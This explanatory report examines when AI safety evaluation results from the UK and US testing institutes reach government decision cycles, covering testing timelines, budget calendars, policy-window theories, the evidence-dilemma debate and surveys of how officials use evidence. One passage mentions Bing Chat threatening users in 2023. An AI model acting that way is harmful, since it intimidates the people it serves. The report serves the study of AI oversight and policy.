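# When AI safety evaluation results reach governments, and whether governments act on them

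## Evaluation results and government calendars

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Testers may ask a model virology questions, give it tools and a simulated company network to break into, or spend hours trying to get an answer it should refuse to give. A test run before the model's public release is a pre-deployment evaluation. Developers run such tests on their own models, and since November 2023 governments have set up institutes to run them independently. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its work predates the change.

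Governments are among the intended users of evaluation results, and they follow their own calendars. A government body proposes a measure, consults on it, decides and later reviews it. This recurring sequence is called a decision cycle. Each cycle has a few decision points, which are dates when evidence can still change the outcome. They often fall weeks or months before the announcement that outsiders mistake for the decision.

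Even a well-timed result seldom settles what a government should do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from its first year, the AI Security Institute described an evaluation as a snapshot and judged the science too young to certify any system as safe. Automated question sets cover many topics with little effort but support only weak claims alone. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, examines fewer areas in more depth. Studies that compare people working with and without the model are slow and need careful design. An official therefore has to know which method produced a finding before deciding how much to rely on it.

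### The forms a result takes

Developers usually report their own test results in a system card, a document published with a new model that sometimes also summarises what outside testers found. A government institute may issue a technical report on a single model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists one such assessment, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose parameters anyone can download.

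A trends report, such as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, pools results across many models and months. Evaluators can use the pooled results to answer questions that they couldn't answer by testing one model. For instance, the institute puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. A confidential briefing can include details that would help an attacker, and it can reach a minister before any report is ready, but people who weren't briefed can't check it.

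Evaluation results can also reach governments in a letter to a minister or parliamentary committee. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he told Byrne that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that no organisation outside the US had been given Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A letter has a named reader and usually makes a single point. It leaves out nearly everything a specialist would need to dispute the finding. Packaging is the general term for choices like these about length, framing, messenger, and whether the document recommends anything.

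### From model access to a decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and offers it to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. The testers need more access than the public will get, so AISI asks for a version without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular talks with the developer's engineers. Negotiating this access can use up part of the six weeks before any test begins.

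In the scheme that AISI set out as its ideal, testing then proceeds in tiers. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. If the results are surprising, a standard tier with manual work takes another one to two weeks. An elevated tier, with full expert red-teaming and perhaps a study with human participants, can take several more weeks. If "several" means three, a model that goes through every tier needs about a month of testing, plus time to check and write up the last results.

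AISI shortens the analysis by designing the tests, deciding how to score them and drafting the report before its staff load the model. The draft includes the kind of headline claims they expect to make.

An evaluation's lead time is the time from its start until a decision-maker can use the result. An evaluation that starts on day *s* with a lead time of *L* days can inform a decision on day *d* only if *s* + *L* ≤ *d*. Evaluators control *s* only when they already have access, and the decision-maker usually sets *d*.

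The length of the testing window is also negotiated. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. AISI's full sequence would fit easily into 90 days, barely into 30 and not at all into 14. The comparison is rough because the order concerns cyber capabilities, while AISI also tests for other dangers.

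Clearance follows analysis. At this stage somebody decides who may see the result, and can hold back a finished finding. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the new order into effect. Internal testing went on. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That cannot be quite right, because the centre's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, after the instruction. This assessment may have been an exception because the model is Chinese.

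Clearance also means that a result's lead time depends on who has access to it. In June, a security official with access to CAISI's internal work could use a finding that members of Congress could not. By August, members were asking why the reports had stopped.

Publication comes last, if at all, but can be quick. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. The lead time, however, runs from whenever testing started, not from the announcement.

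### What AISI and CAISI may do

AISI is a research directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can test models that developers choose to share, publish its findings, brief ministers and security agencies, and tell developers about flaws. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that a power to compel access would require legislation.

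In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It restored access after 17 days, which can be all the time available for a pre-deployment evaluation. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Some of AISI's influence does not depend on government decisions. Its red team reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them and alone decides whether to release the model. The first decision that a pre-deployment result can change is therefore usually one made by a company.

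CAISI sits in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The centre had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026, since no bill to provide one had passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to AP.

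CAISI's mandate gives it no power to hold back a model, and the June order did not change that. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standards and determines which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch an error. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) adds that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Earlier in the year, however, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports.

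AI testers in Washington are moving closer to the officials who make decisions. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Critics told AP that findings might be altered or muted. Others thought the unit would gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since findings may reach the president sooner but take longer to reach everyone else.

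### Who decides, and when

A finance ministry decides whether a testing programme gets money. In the UK, the Treasury announced on 31 July 2026 that the Budget would fall on 28 October, and HM Treasury's *Budget to move power and money out of Westminster* (2026) gave outsiders until 9 September to submit representations. Anyone who began an evaluation on the day of the announcement had 40 days to finish it, because the deadline fell seven weeks before the speech. A month of testing would have left little time for checking and drafting. AISI has longer, because its department can talk to Treasury officials directly. By Budget day the measures are fixed, and a new finding can do little more than be quoted in the debate.

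Larger sums depend on the spending review, which sets departmental budgets for several years at a time. The next is due in 2027, and the chancellor, John Healey, has already put off his plans for meeting NATO defence commitments until that review, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). A case for expanding AISI over several years would have to reach officials while departments are still preparing their bids.

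Congress controls US spending. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, but agencies send their requests to the White House budget office about a year earlier, so a finding from September 2026 can still shape the request for fiscal 2028. The fiscal 2027 process has run late. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly repeats last year's funding, was due to expire on 11 December. Such a law generally rules out new programmes unless Congress grants an exception, called an anomaly, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026). An evaluator with evidence for a new programme could try to influence the list of anomalies or the committee's text, which for the Commerce Department came out on 12 November.

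The budget office has asked for anomalies covering an extension to 31 March 2027. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that this extension would let the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January with Democratic majorities, revisit both spending levels and policy conditions. An evaluation finding that misses the November drafts might therefore still be in time for the February ones.

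Legislatures also have deadlines for passing bills. A US bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors must start again. A UK parliamentary session usually lasts about a year, and unfinished government bills fall at its end unless Parliament agrees to carry them over. A bill is easiest to influence before publication. After that, committee hearings and amendments offer further chances, but these narrow as the votes approach. Influencing a bill is harder when the legislature is busy. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) shows funding, defence, farm and transport measures all competing for time in the weeks around 11 December. A finding is unlikely to affect legislation in such a period unless it comes with a ready amendment.

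Regulators can act without a new statute, but only within the powers an existing one gives them. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments (often for 30 to 60 days), and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Evidence has most effect before the proposal, while staff are still choosing among options. Evidence submitted during the comment period enters the official record, and the agency must respond to it if it raises a significant point. The agency may disregard evidence that arrives later. Even timely comments can change the proposal only so much, because courts require the final rule to follow reasonably from it. Congress can also interrupt the process. For example, the current stopgap law bars the White House budget office from finalising new rules on federal grants before 11 December.

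A head of government can move fastest. The June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary testing framework, and the White House declared it final on 3 August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House published neither the text nor the testing metrics, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the document was still secret in September. Outside evaluators had two months to influence the framework and no draft to comment on. *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (TechRadar) reports that Trump created the force in October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they should be due in early 2027.

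Elections and changes of government can disrupt all of these calendars. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Healey replaced Rachel Reeves at the Treasury. If Starmer or Reeves had absorbed a briefing in June, its most important reader was no longer in post by August. New ministers also reopen questions that their predecessors had settled, and theorists of policy windows (short periods when attention, a workable proposal and political will coincide) say such turnover can open one.

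International summits have the most visible dates and perhaps the least flexible. Governments met on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Burnham has said AI will be the main focus of the UK's presidency of the G20. Diplomats negotiate most of a summit's text before the leaders arrive. Evidence can change the wording while drafts are circulating, but by the opening day it can change only speeches and, occasionally, a side agreement. The text seldom binds anyone until a national legislature or regulator acts on it.

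### What counts as use

Uptake is any use of a finding by a government, from changing a decision to justifying one already made. It is usually divided into three kinds, following Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who spent decades studying how officials use research. In instrumental use, a finding directly shapes a decision, as when US road-safety regulators use data from their crash tests to set vehicle standards. Conceptual use changes how officials understand a problem, without being tied to a particular decision. For example, an official who learns that open models trail closed ones by only a few months may stop assuming that restrictions on closed models provide years of safety. Symbolic use supports a position already taken, as when a minister who has already chosen voluntary testing quotes a reassuring result in a press release.

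Counting citations confuses these uses and misses some of them. Symbolic use produces citations almost by definition, while a changed assumption may leave no trace in any document. Officials cannot openly cite a classified benchmark or a private briefing, even if it decided the matter. A count also misses cases in which a government leaves its rules unchanged because of a result. Security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Mythos, but those citations measure the experts' attention, not the findings' influence on a government. Establishing that influence would require knowing what officials intended before they saw the result and what they did afterwards, and public records rarely show what they intended.

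## Theories and models of timing

Political scientists have studied when governments act on an issue, and economists have studied when they should act if better information may arrive later. Both questions apply to safety evaluations, because a result has to arrive while officials are willing to use it and while it still describes the models in use.

### Policy windows

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked why some issues reach the top of the agenda after years of neglect. He answered by describing policymaking as three mostly independent processes, a model now called the multiple streams framework.

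The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems because of routine statistics, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists in ministries, universities and think tanks revise these for years, and a proposal survives if it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for it. The politics stream consists of elections, ministerial turnover, public mood and organised interests. A window is a chance to join all three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting in their 2024 guide to the framework. Someone has to use the window, and Kingdon's term for such people was policy entrepreneurs. They are officials, legislators or outsiders who put their own time and reputation behind a proposal.

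Zohlnhöfer writes in *Multiple Streams and Policy Change* that a policy window opens when a problem comes to seem urgent or when politics changes, for instance through a new government or a shift in public opinion. Kingdon also noticed that some windows open on schedule, such as when a budget is due or an expiring law comes up for renewal.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If the finding arrives before anyone in office wants to act, it joins a long list of known problems and changes little at first. It can still matter later, because specialists have time to build a proposal around it. But somebody has to keep drawing attention to it, and AI findings become outdated faster than hospital statistics.

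If the finding arrives while a policy window is open, its effect depends on whether a proposal is ready. When an evaluator reports a danger without suggesting a remedy, officials have to find one, and the window may close before anyone has drafted it. If the finding arrives after the window closes, attention has moved elsewhere, and officials rarely want to reopen a question they have just settled. They may quote the finding to defend their decision. Otherwise it goes unused until the next window, which could be a year away for a budget and several years away for a spending review.

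An alarming result can also open a window by itself. In that case nobody can call it early or late until officials have reacted.

The main objection to the framework is that researchers often identify windows only in hindsight. Anyone studying a law that passed can usually find a worried public, a proposal and a willing minister in the months before it. Researchers less often study cases where all three were present and no law followed. DeLeo and colleagues list a lack of empirical research and inconsistent definitions of key concepts among the most prominent criticisms, and they wrote their guide partly to answer them. Some windows, such as a change of government, are easier to define in advance because their dates don't depend on what the government does next. Perceived importance is harder to define, because a researcher who infers it from the government's action can't then use it to explain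 that action.

Two narrower criticisms matter for evaluations. Howlett et al. (2016) argue that the framework needs revision before it can cover what happens after officials have set the agenda and formulated a policy. An evaluation result that arrives too late to influence the agenda may still be in time to inform a technical standard, enforcement guidance or a review. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that the framework rests on too narrow an idea of ambiguity and ignores situations of high epistemic uncertainty. Ambiguity means people can see the same problem in more than one way, whereas epistemic uncertainty means they lack the facts. A test can reduce uncertainty about whether a model helps an attacker, but it can't settle whether officials should treat that help as a matter of security, consumer protection or trade.

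### Punctuated equilibrium

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, asked why policy in most fields barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium and attributed it to the scarcity of attention. A cabinet or legislature can deal with only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists. Such a group often becomes a policy monopoly, meaning that it controls the decisions and its members share a favourable view of what they govern.

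US civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. After the Second World War, a single commission and a single congressional committee ran the field and presented it as cheap, modern energy. As safety worries spread, critics took the issue to other committees, the courts and state regulators. Each new forum drew more attention and, in turn, more critics, and the monopoly collapsed within a few years.

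On this account, an early result goes to the specialists in charge, who fit it into their existing view, perhaps with a small adjustment. Pressure builds as they keep setting evidence aside, so when attention finally comes, the correction can be much larger than the latest finding justifies. A result that arrives while attention is rising may have an effect out of proportion to its quality. After the change, further results go to new institutions with their own habits, and may lead only to small adjustments for a decade.

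Both theories treat late results as the worst timed, but they differ slightly on early ones. In Kingdon's theory, an early finding needs someone to keep bringing it up, while in Baumgartner and Jones's it can also contribute to a later upheaval even if nobody remembers that particular finding.

It is unclear whether AI policy is old enough to have monopolies. The US testing order of June 2026 may be creating one around the director of the National Security Agency. If that arrangement lasts, later evaluation results will have to pass through the same few people.

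The main objection to punctuated equilibrium is that it predicts the overall pattern of change but not when changes will happen. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later collected decades of US budget data and found, as they expected, many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than a normal distribution would give. An evaluator can infer that most years will bring nothing and some year will bring a lot, but not which year. The budget data also don't fully establish that attention causes this pattern. If some programmes are naturally more volatile than others, pooling them produces a similar distribution even when attention plays no part.

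### Waiting when a decision cannot be undone

Neither theory settles whether a government should wait for a better test. The standard treatment in economics is a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about building on wild land. A developer can build next year on land left wild this year but can't restore a valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and more information is coming, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues the reversible choice because it leaves out the option value of waiting.

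An invented example shows how valuable waiting can be. A government must decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights, the parameters that anyone could then copy and run. Publication brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a harm of 8 if it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is better than the 0 from never publishing. If a test will show in a year whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, then waiting and publishing only a safe model is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. Waiting is better than publishing now as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than 8.

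This argument does not justify delaying regulation in general, though people sometimes use it that way. It applies only if new information arrives during the delay, so waiting a year is useless if nobody is running a test. It also favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which may be regulating or waiting. A registration requirement is easy to repeal, whereas nobody can recall a model once it is published. But a licensing agency with its own staff and a compliance industry around it may be nearly permanent.

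In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct.

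Critics object that a technology does not always become harder to control as people learn more about its effects. For example, governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer long after industry had come to depend on them, partly because substitutes appeared. People can also learn about a technology's effects before it is in mass use. Pre-deployment evaluations are meant to provide some of this knowledge, at least for harms that a test can reproduce.

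### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report named the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on an AI risk before the evidence is firm may adopt useless or harmful measures, but one that waits may leave the public exposed. One group of researchers has emphasised the downsides of acting on weak evidence, and another the downsides of demanding strong evidence first.

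Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors made the first case in a 2024 web article, and a larger group developed it in 2025. They argue that policy should follow scientific understanding, not hype, and that AI policy is easy to get wrong. Experts disagree widely about whether AI will enable biological attacks or escape human control. The field also has no established way to certify findings as credible or reconcile conflicting ones, whereas medicine formally grades clinical evidence. The group therefore wants officials to ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine. If the added danger is small, restricting models does little for safety, and the same effort might do more good elsewhere. Tighter control over suppliers of biological materials, for instance, would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

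The strongest version of this position, from 2025, still calls for governments to act. It acknowledges that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used appeals to evidence to delay action. It recommends that governments encourage developers to test models before release, require large developers to disclose safety information, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. It also recommends agreeing in advance which evidence would call for which response, so that people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

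In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to the 2024 article. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but worry that a high evidentiary bar can stop governments from gathering it. For example, requiring developers to report incidents would produce evidence about incidents, but if officials demand proof of harm before they impose the requirement, they may never get that proof.

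Casper and colleagues give several reasons why existing evidence understates some risks. Developers choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, so they catch openly prejudiced answers more easily than subtle bias in how a model describes people. A record of success can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful flights. Much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers in documents that a court might later read, so some evidence is never created unless the law requires firms to keep such records.

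Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a nutrition label requirement does. The paper grants that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argues that it is also the reason to adopt process regulation, such as mandatory registration, risk assessments and incident reports. It lists 15 such measures. In February 2025 it credited the EU with fully adopting nine, and the UK and the US with one each, for having a testing institute. Later laws have made that count out of date.

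They may underestimate the costs. They call the harm from a mistaken registration threshold practically negligible, because it only means that some company fills in forms it didn't need to. That is fair for registration, but an independent risk assessment costs far more. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised similar work, but this answers the objection only for developers of that size. Governments also need staff who can understand the reports. Still, most of the measures they list cost little compared with a wrongly imposed ban, and a government can repeal them if they turn up nothing.

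Both groups now want more testing, more disclosure and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complained that the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in evaluation or incident reporting, and that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The 2025 version includes specific recommendations to policymakers and a disclosure of interests. The groups still disagree, partly about compulsion. Bommasani's group would encourage pre-release testing, while Casper's would let governments require an independent assessment. The deeper disagreement is about what should happen to substantive rules while the evidence is missing, and the answer affects how much an early test is worth.

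### How results age

A test describes the model that the evaluators had on the day they ran it. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and officials decide *L* months after the test, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) by then. When *L* = 12, the factor is 8 for *d* = 4 and about 3.3 for *d* = 7.

Those two values of *d* come from one of the best-known capability measures. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months among models released since 2024, so the faster rate is the better guide to recent models.

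The ageing of results can also be measured without a doubling time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark archive of Epoch AI, a research organisation, to measure how often eight leading developers beat their own best scores. The typical gap between improvements was 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the kind of capability. By this measure, a year-old result is about four improvements out of date.

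The formula can be applied to government calendars. A measure that doubles every four months grows by about a third in the seven weeks between the UK Treasury's deadline for submissions and the Budget speech, which would affect few decisions. The delay is longer in the US budget. A finding from September 2026 can shape the request for fiscal 2028, but that money pays for work done 12 to 24 months after the finding. At the same rate, the measure will have grown 8-fold by the start of that fiscal year and 64-fold by its end.

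The formula also estimates how long a reassuring result stays valid. If a model scores at one *m*th of the level that officials consider dangerous, newer models should reach that level after *d* × log₂(*m*) months. For a model at a quarter of the level, that is 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. An alarming result stays valid longer, because later models can usually do whatever an earlier one could. Findings about safeguards follow neither pattern, because a developer may fix a weakness within days of hearing about it.

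Such extrapolations quickly become unreliable. A small error in *d* compounds, so the estimates for *d* = 4 and *d* = 7 differ by a factor of 2.4 after 12 months and about 14 after 36 months. The rate also changes, as METR's two figures show, and it could slow if computing power or money became scarce. Tests also run out of hard tasks, and the measured trend then depends on a handful of items. Even a correct forecast of task length provides little direct evidence about danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and being able to program for eight times as long does not make a model eight times as useful to somebody growing a pathogen. The formula is a reasonable correction for a lag of a few months, but for a lag of several years its main use is to show officials that they will need a new test.

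### A worked example

In this invented example, a model is dangerous with probability 0.5. If it is safe, a rule against it deprives society of 2 units of benefit a month. If it is dangerous, it causes 4 units of harm a month without a rule. The government can impose or lift the rule at months 0 and 12, and the example ends at month 24.

Without a test, keeping the rule costs an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 a month, and going without it costs 0.5 × 4 = 2. The government therefore keeps the rule throughout, at a total cost of 24. With a test of accuracy *p*, it imposes the rule when the test indicates danger and lifts it otherwise. It errs with probability 1 − *p* in either direction, so the average monthly cost is 0.5 × (1 − *p*) × 2 + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) × 4 = 3(1 − *p*). The cost is 0.9 with a 70%-accurate test and 0.3 with a 90%-accurate one. If the test is right less than two-thirds of the time,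 the government does better by ignoring it and keeping the rule.

| Evidence available | Cost, months 0–12 | Cost, months 12–24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 70% test at month 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| 90% test, ready at month 3, used at month 12 | 12 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| 90% test, decision reopened at month 3 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| 70% test at month 0, aged to 50% by month 12 | 10.8 | 12 | 22.8 |
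| 90% test, aged to 70% by month 12 | 12 | 10.8 | 22.8 |

The slower, better test does much better than the quick one if its accuracy lasts, even though it goes unused for nine months. That wait loses 6.3, the difference between 15.6 and 9.3. The government could recover that amount by reopening the decision at month 3, for instance through a trigger, which is a result agreed in advance that sets off a specified action whenever it occurs. In this example, reopening the decision saves more than twice as much as the quick test, which saves 2.4 compared with no test.

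The difference between the two tests disappears if their results go out of date. Suppose that by month 12 the developer has updated the model so much that the slow test's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the quick test is no better than a coin toss. Using either test now leads to a loss of 22.8, barely less than having no test. The slow test has lost most of its value by the time the government can act on it. The quick test was useful for a year, after which the government falls back on the rule.

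These rankings depend on what the government does without evidence. In the example above, it regulates by default, which is the mistake with the smaller loss under these assumptions. Suppose instead that it leaves the model alone until a test indicates danger. The first 12 months without evidence then add a loss of 24, and using the 90% test at month 12 brings the total to 27.6. The 70% test at month 0 still gives a total loss of 21.6, so the quick test is now better, even before accounting for ageing.

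Requiring strong evidence changes the ranking of the tests again. If officials want to be 90% sure of danger before they impose a rule, they never act on a positive result from the 70% test. Their loss over the two years is then 48, compared with 27.6 for the late 90% test. A high standard of evidence thus makes quick tests useless and makes a government depend on slow ones, which in a fast-moving field may be out of date when it uses them. This supports Casper's group, but only with the losses assumed here. If a wrong rule did far more harm than a missing one, the government would be right to wait for a strong result before regulating the model.

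The example makes simplifying assumptions that would matter in practice. It assumes that changing the rule imposes no burden and that harm accumulates evenly, but one irreversible catastrophe in month 2 would make a first year without a rule look much worse. It also assumes that, for each test, alarming and reassuring results go out of date at the same rate, although alarming results should stay valid longer.

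### A simulated regulator

A simulation could in principle model behaviour instead of assuming these costs. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market with six developers, a benchmark evaluator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder, 51 groups of customers and a regulator. Each run has 40 rounds, which represent months. In some runs every decision follows fixed rules, and in others a large language model plays the developers, funders and regulator.

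The regulator has to wait between interventions. In the rule-based runs, the wait is 3 months for a request for voluntary commitments, 4 for an advisory, 6 for a disclosure requirement, 8 for an audit and 10 for a sanction. An emergency investigation can start immediately. In the language-model runs, the wait is 3 months after any intervention.

Dave and colleagues report no finding on regulatory lag. They never varied the waiting periods in their simulations, so they cannot tell whether a faster regulator would have done better. They removed the regulator in some runs but drew no conclusion about its effect. The effects of removing individual parts of the market were mostly small or changed direction from run to run. They also describe one run in which a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a month and the regulator ordered an audit five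 months later, but a single simulated case is only anecdotal evidence.

Dave and colleagues set out to study benchmark secrecy. When the evaluator kept test questions and their weighting private, the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction in the language-model runs shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three. In a comparison closer to timing, the evaluator kept the original weighting but published scores only every three months, with some added measurement noise. The gap widened in 40 to 70% of runs, depending on the benchmark, which is roughly what chance would produce. Slower publication alone had no consistent effect, but the study measured customer satisfaction, not the regulator's actions.

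Running the same market with the waiting periods halved and then doubled would be cheap, since a rule-based run costs a tiny fraction of the one or two dollars a language-model run costs. But the rule-based regulator would need changing first, because it responds mainly to how often incidents occur and ignores safety evaluation results.

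## Surveys of officials and experiments with them

To find out what makes officials use evidence, researchers mainly either ask the people involved or give evidence to randomly chosen officials and see whether they act differently from the rest. In surveys and interviews, people often complain about timing. The experiments are more informative about how officials weigh a finding and who should deliver it.

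### What people say gets in the way

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) collected 145 studies of what helps or hinders the use of evidence in policy. The studies dated from 2000 to 2012, covered more than 50 countries and mostly concerned health. The reviewers counted how many studies reported each factor as a barrier and how many as a facilitator.

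| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as a facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance or reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing or opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Format of findings | 18 | 26 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |

Timing is the third most common barrier, named by 40% of the 105 studies that reported any barrier. Only 19% of the 124 studies that reported any facilitator named timing as one. Collaboration, by contrast, was named by a larger share of the studies reporting facilitators than of those reporting barriers. People may notice timing mainly when it is bad, since research that arrives at the right time just seems relevant.

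Oliver and colleagues also describe the timing category in two ways, sometimes as research arriving late and sometimes as officials having no time or opportunity to use research. The figure of 42 therefore probably overstates how many studies found complaints about late results. Evaluators can deal with lateness by starting earlier, but officials with little time need shorter documents.

The review updated one by Innvaer and colleagues (2002), which covered 24 studies, all in health and mainly from OECD countries. Timeliness was already among the main facilitators, and a lack of it among the main barriers. People in those studies also said officials preferred research with clear recommendations and research that confirmed existing policy. The other obstacles they named were mutual mistrust, too little personal contact, and struggles over power and budgets.

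Oliver and colleagues are wary of the agreement between the two reviews. They would expect obstacles to differ between poor and rich countries, and between criminal justice and health. They suggest that the answers may look alike because most researchers used similar surveys and short interviews.

Few of the 145 studies checked what officials actually did. The reviewers counted 109 that reported perceptions and 64 that reported experiences, but only 14 that offered documentary proof and 11 that offered direct observations of how officials used evidence. Studies that questioned both researchers and officials often included more researchers. Researchers may find it easier to blame the timing of an unread report than the report itself, and officials may call a study late because that is more polite than saying it was unwelcome. The reviewers also counted mentions without judging how much each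 factor mattered, so a barrier that few people mentioned could still be the most damaging. Measurement was still weak several years later. According to Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021), many studies of research use were largely qualitative, and most quantitative measures were underdeveloped or came from a single region or setting.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, gave senior US federal employees a list of ten practical barriers, including lack of time and lack of funding. The employees most often chose uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action and difficulty working out what evidence-based recommendations imply. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) cites an Australian survey in which more than 90% of policymakers searched the internet for research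 but fewer than a third emailed or phoned academics. If officials who work on AI behave similarly, many will read an evaluation when they choose, with nobody there to explain it.

### A briefing for Brazilian mayors

Some of the best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues report two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that trains mayors and represents their interests to the federal government.

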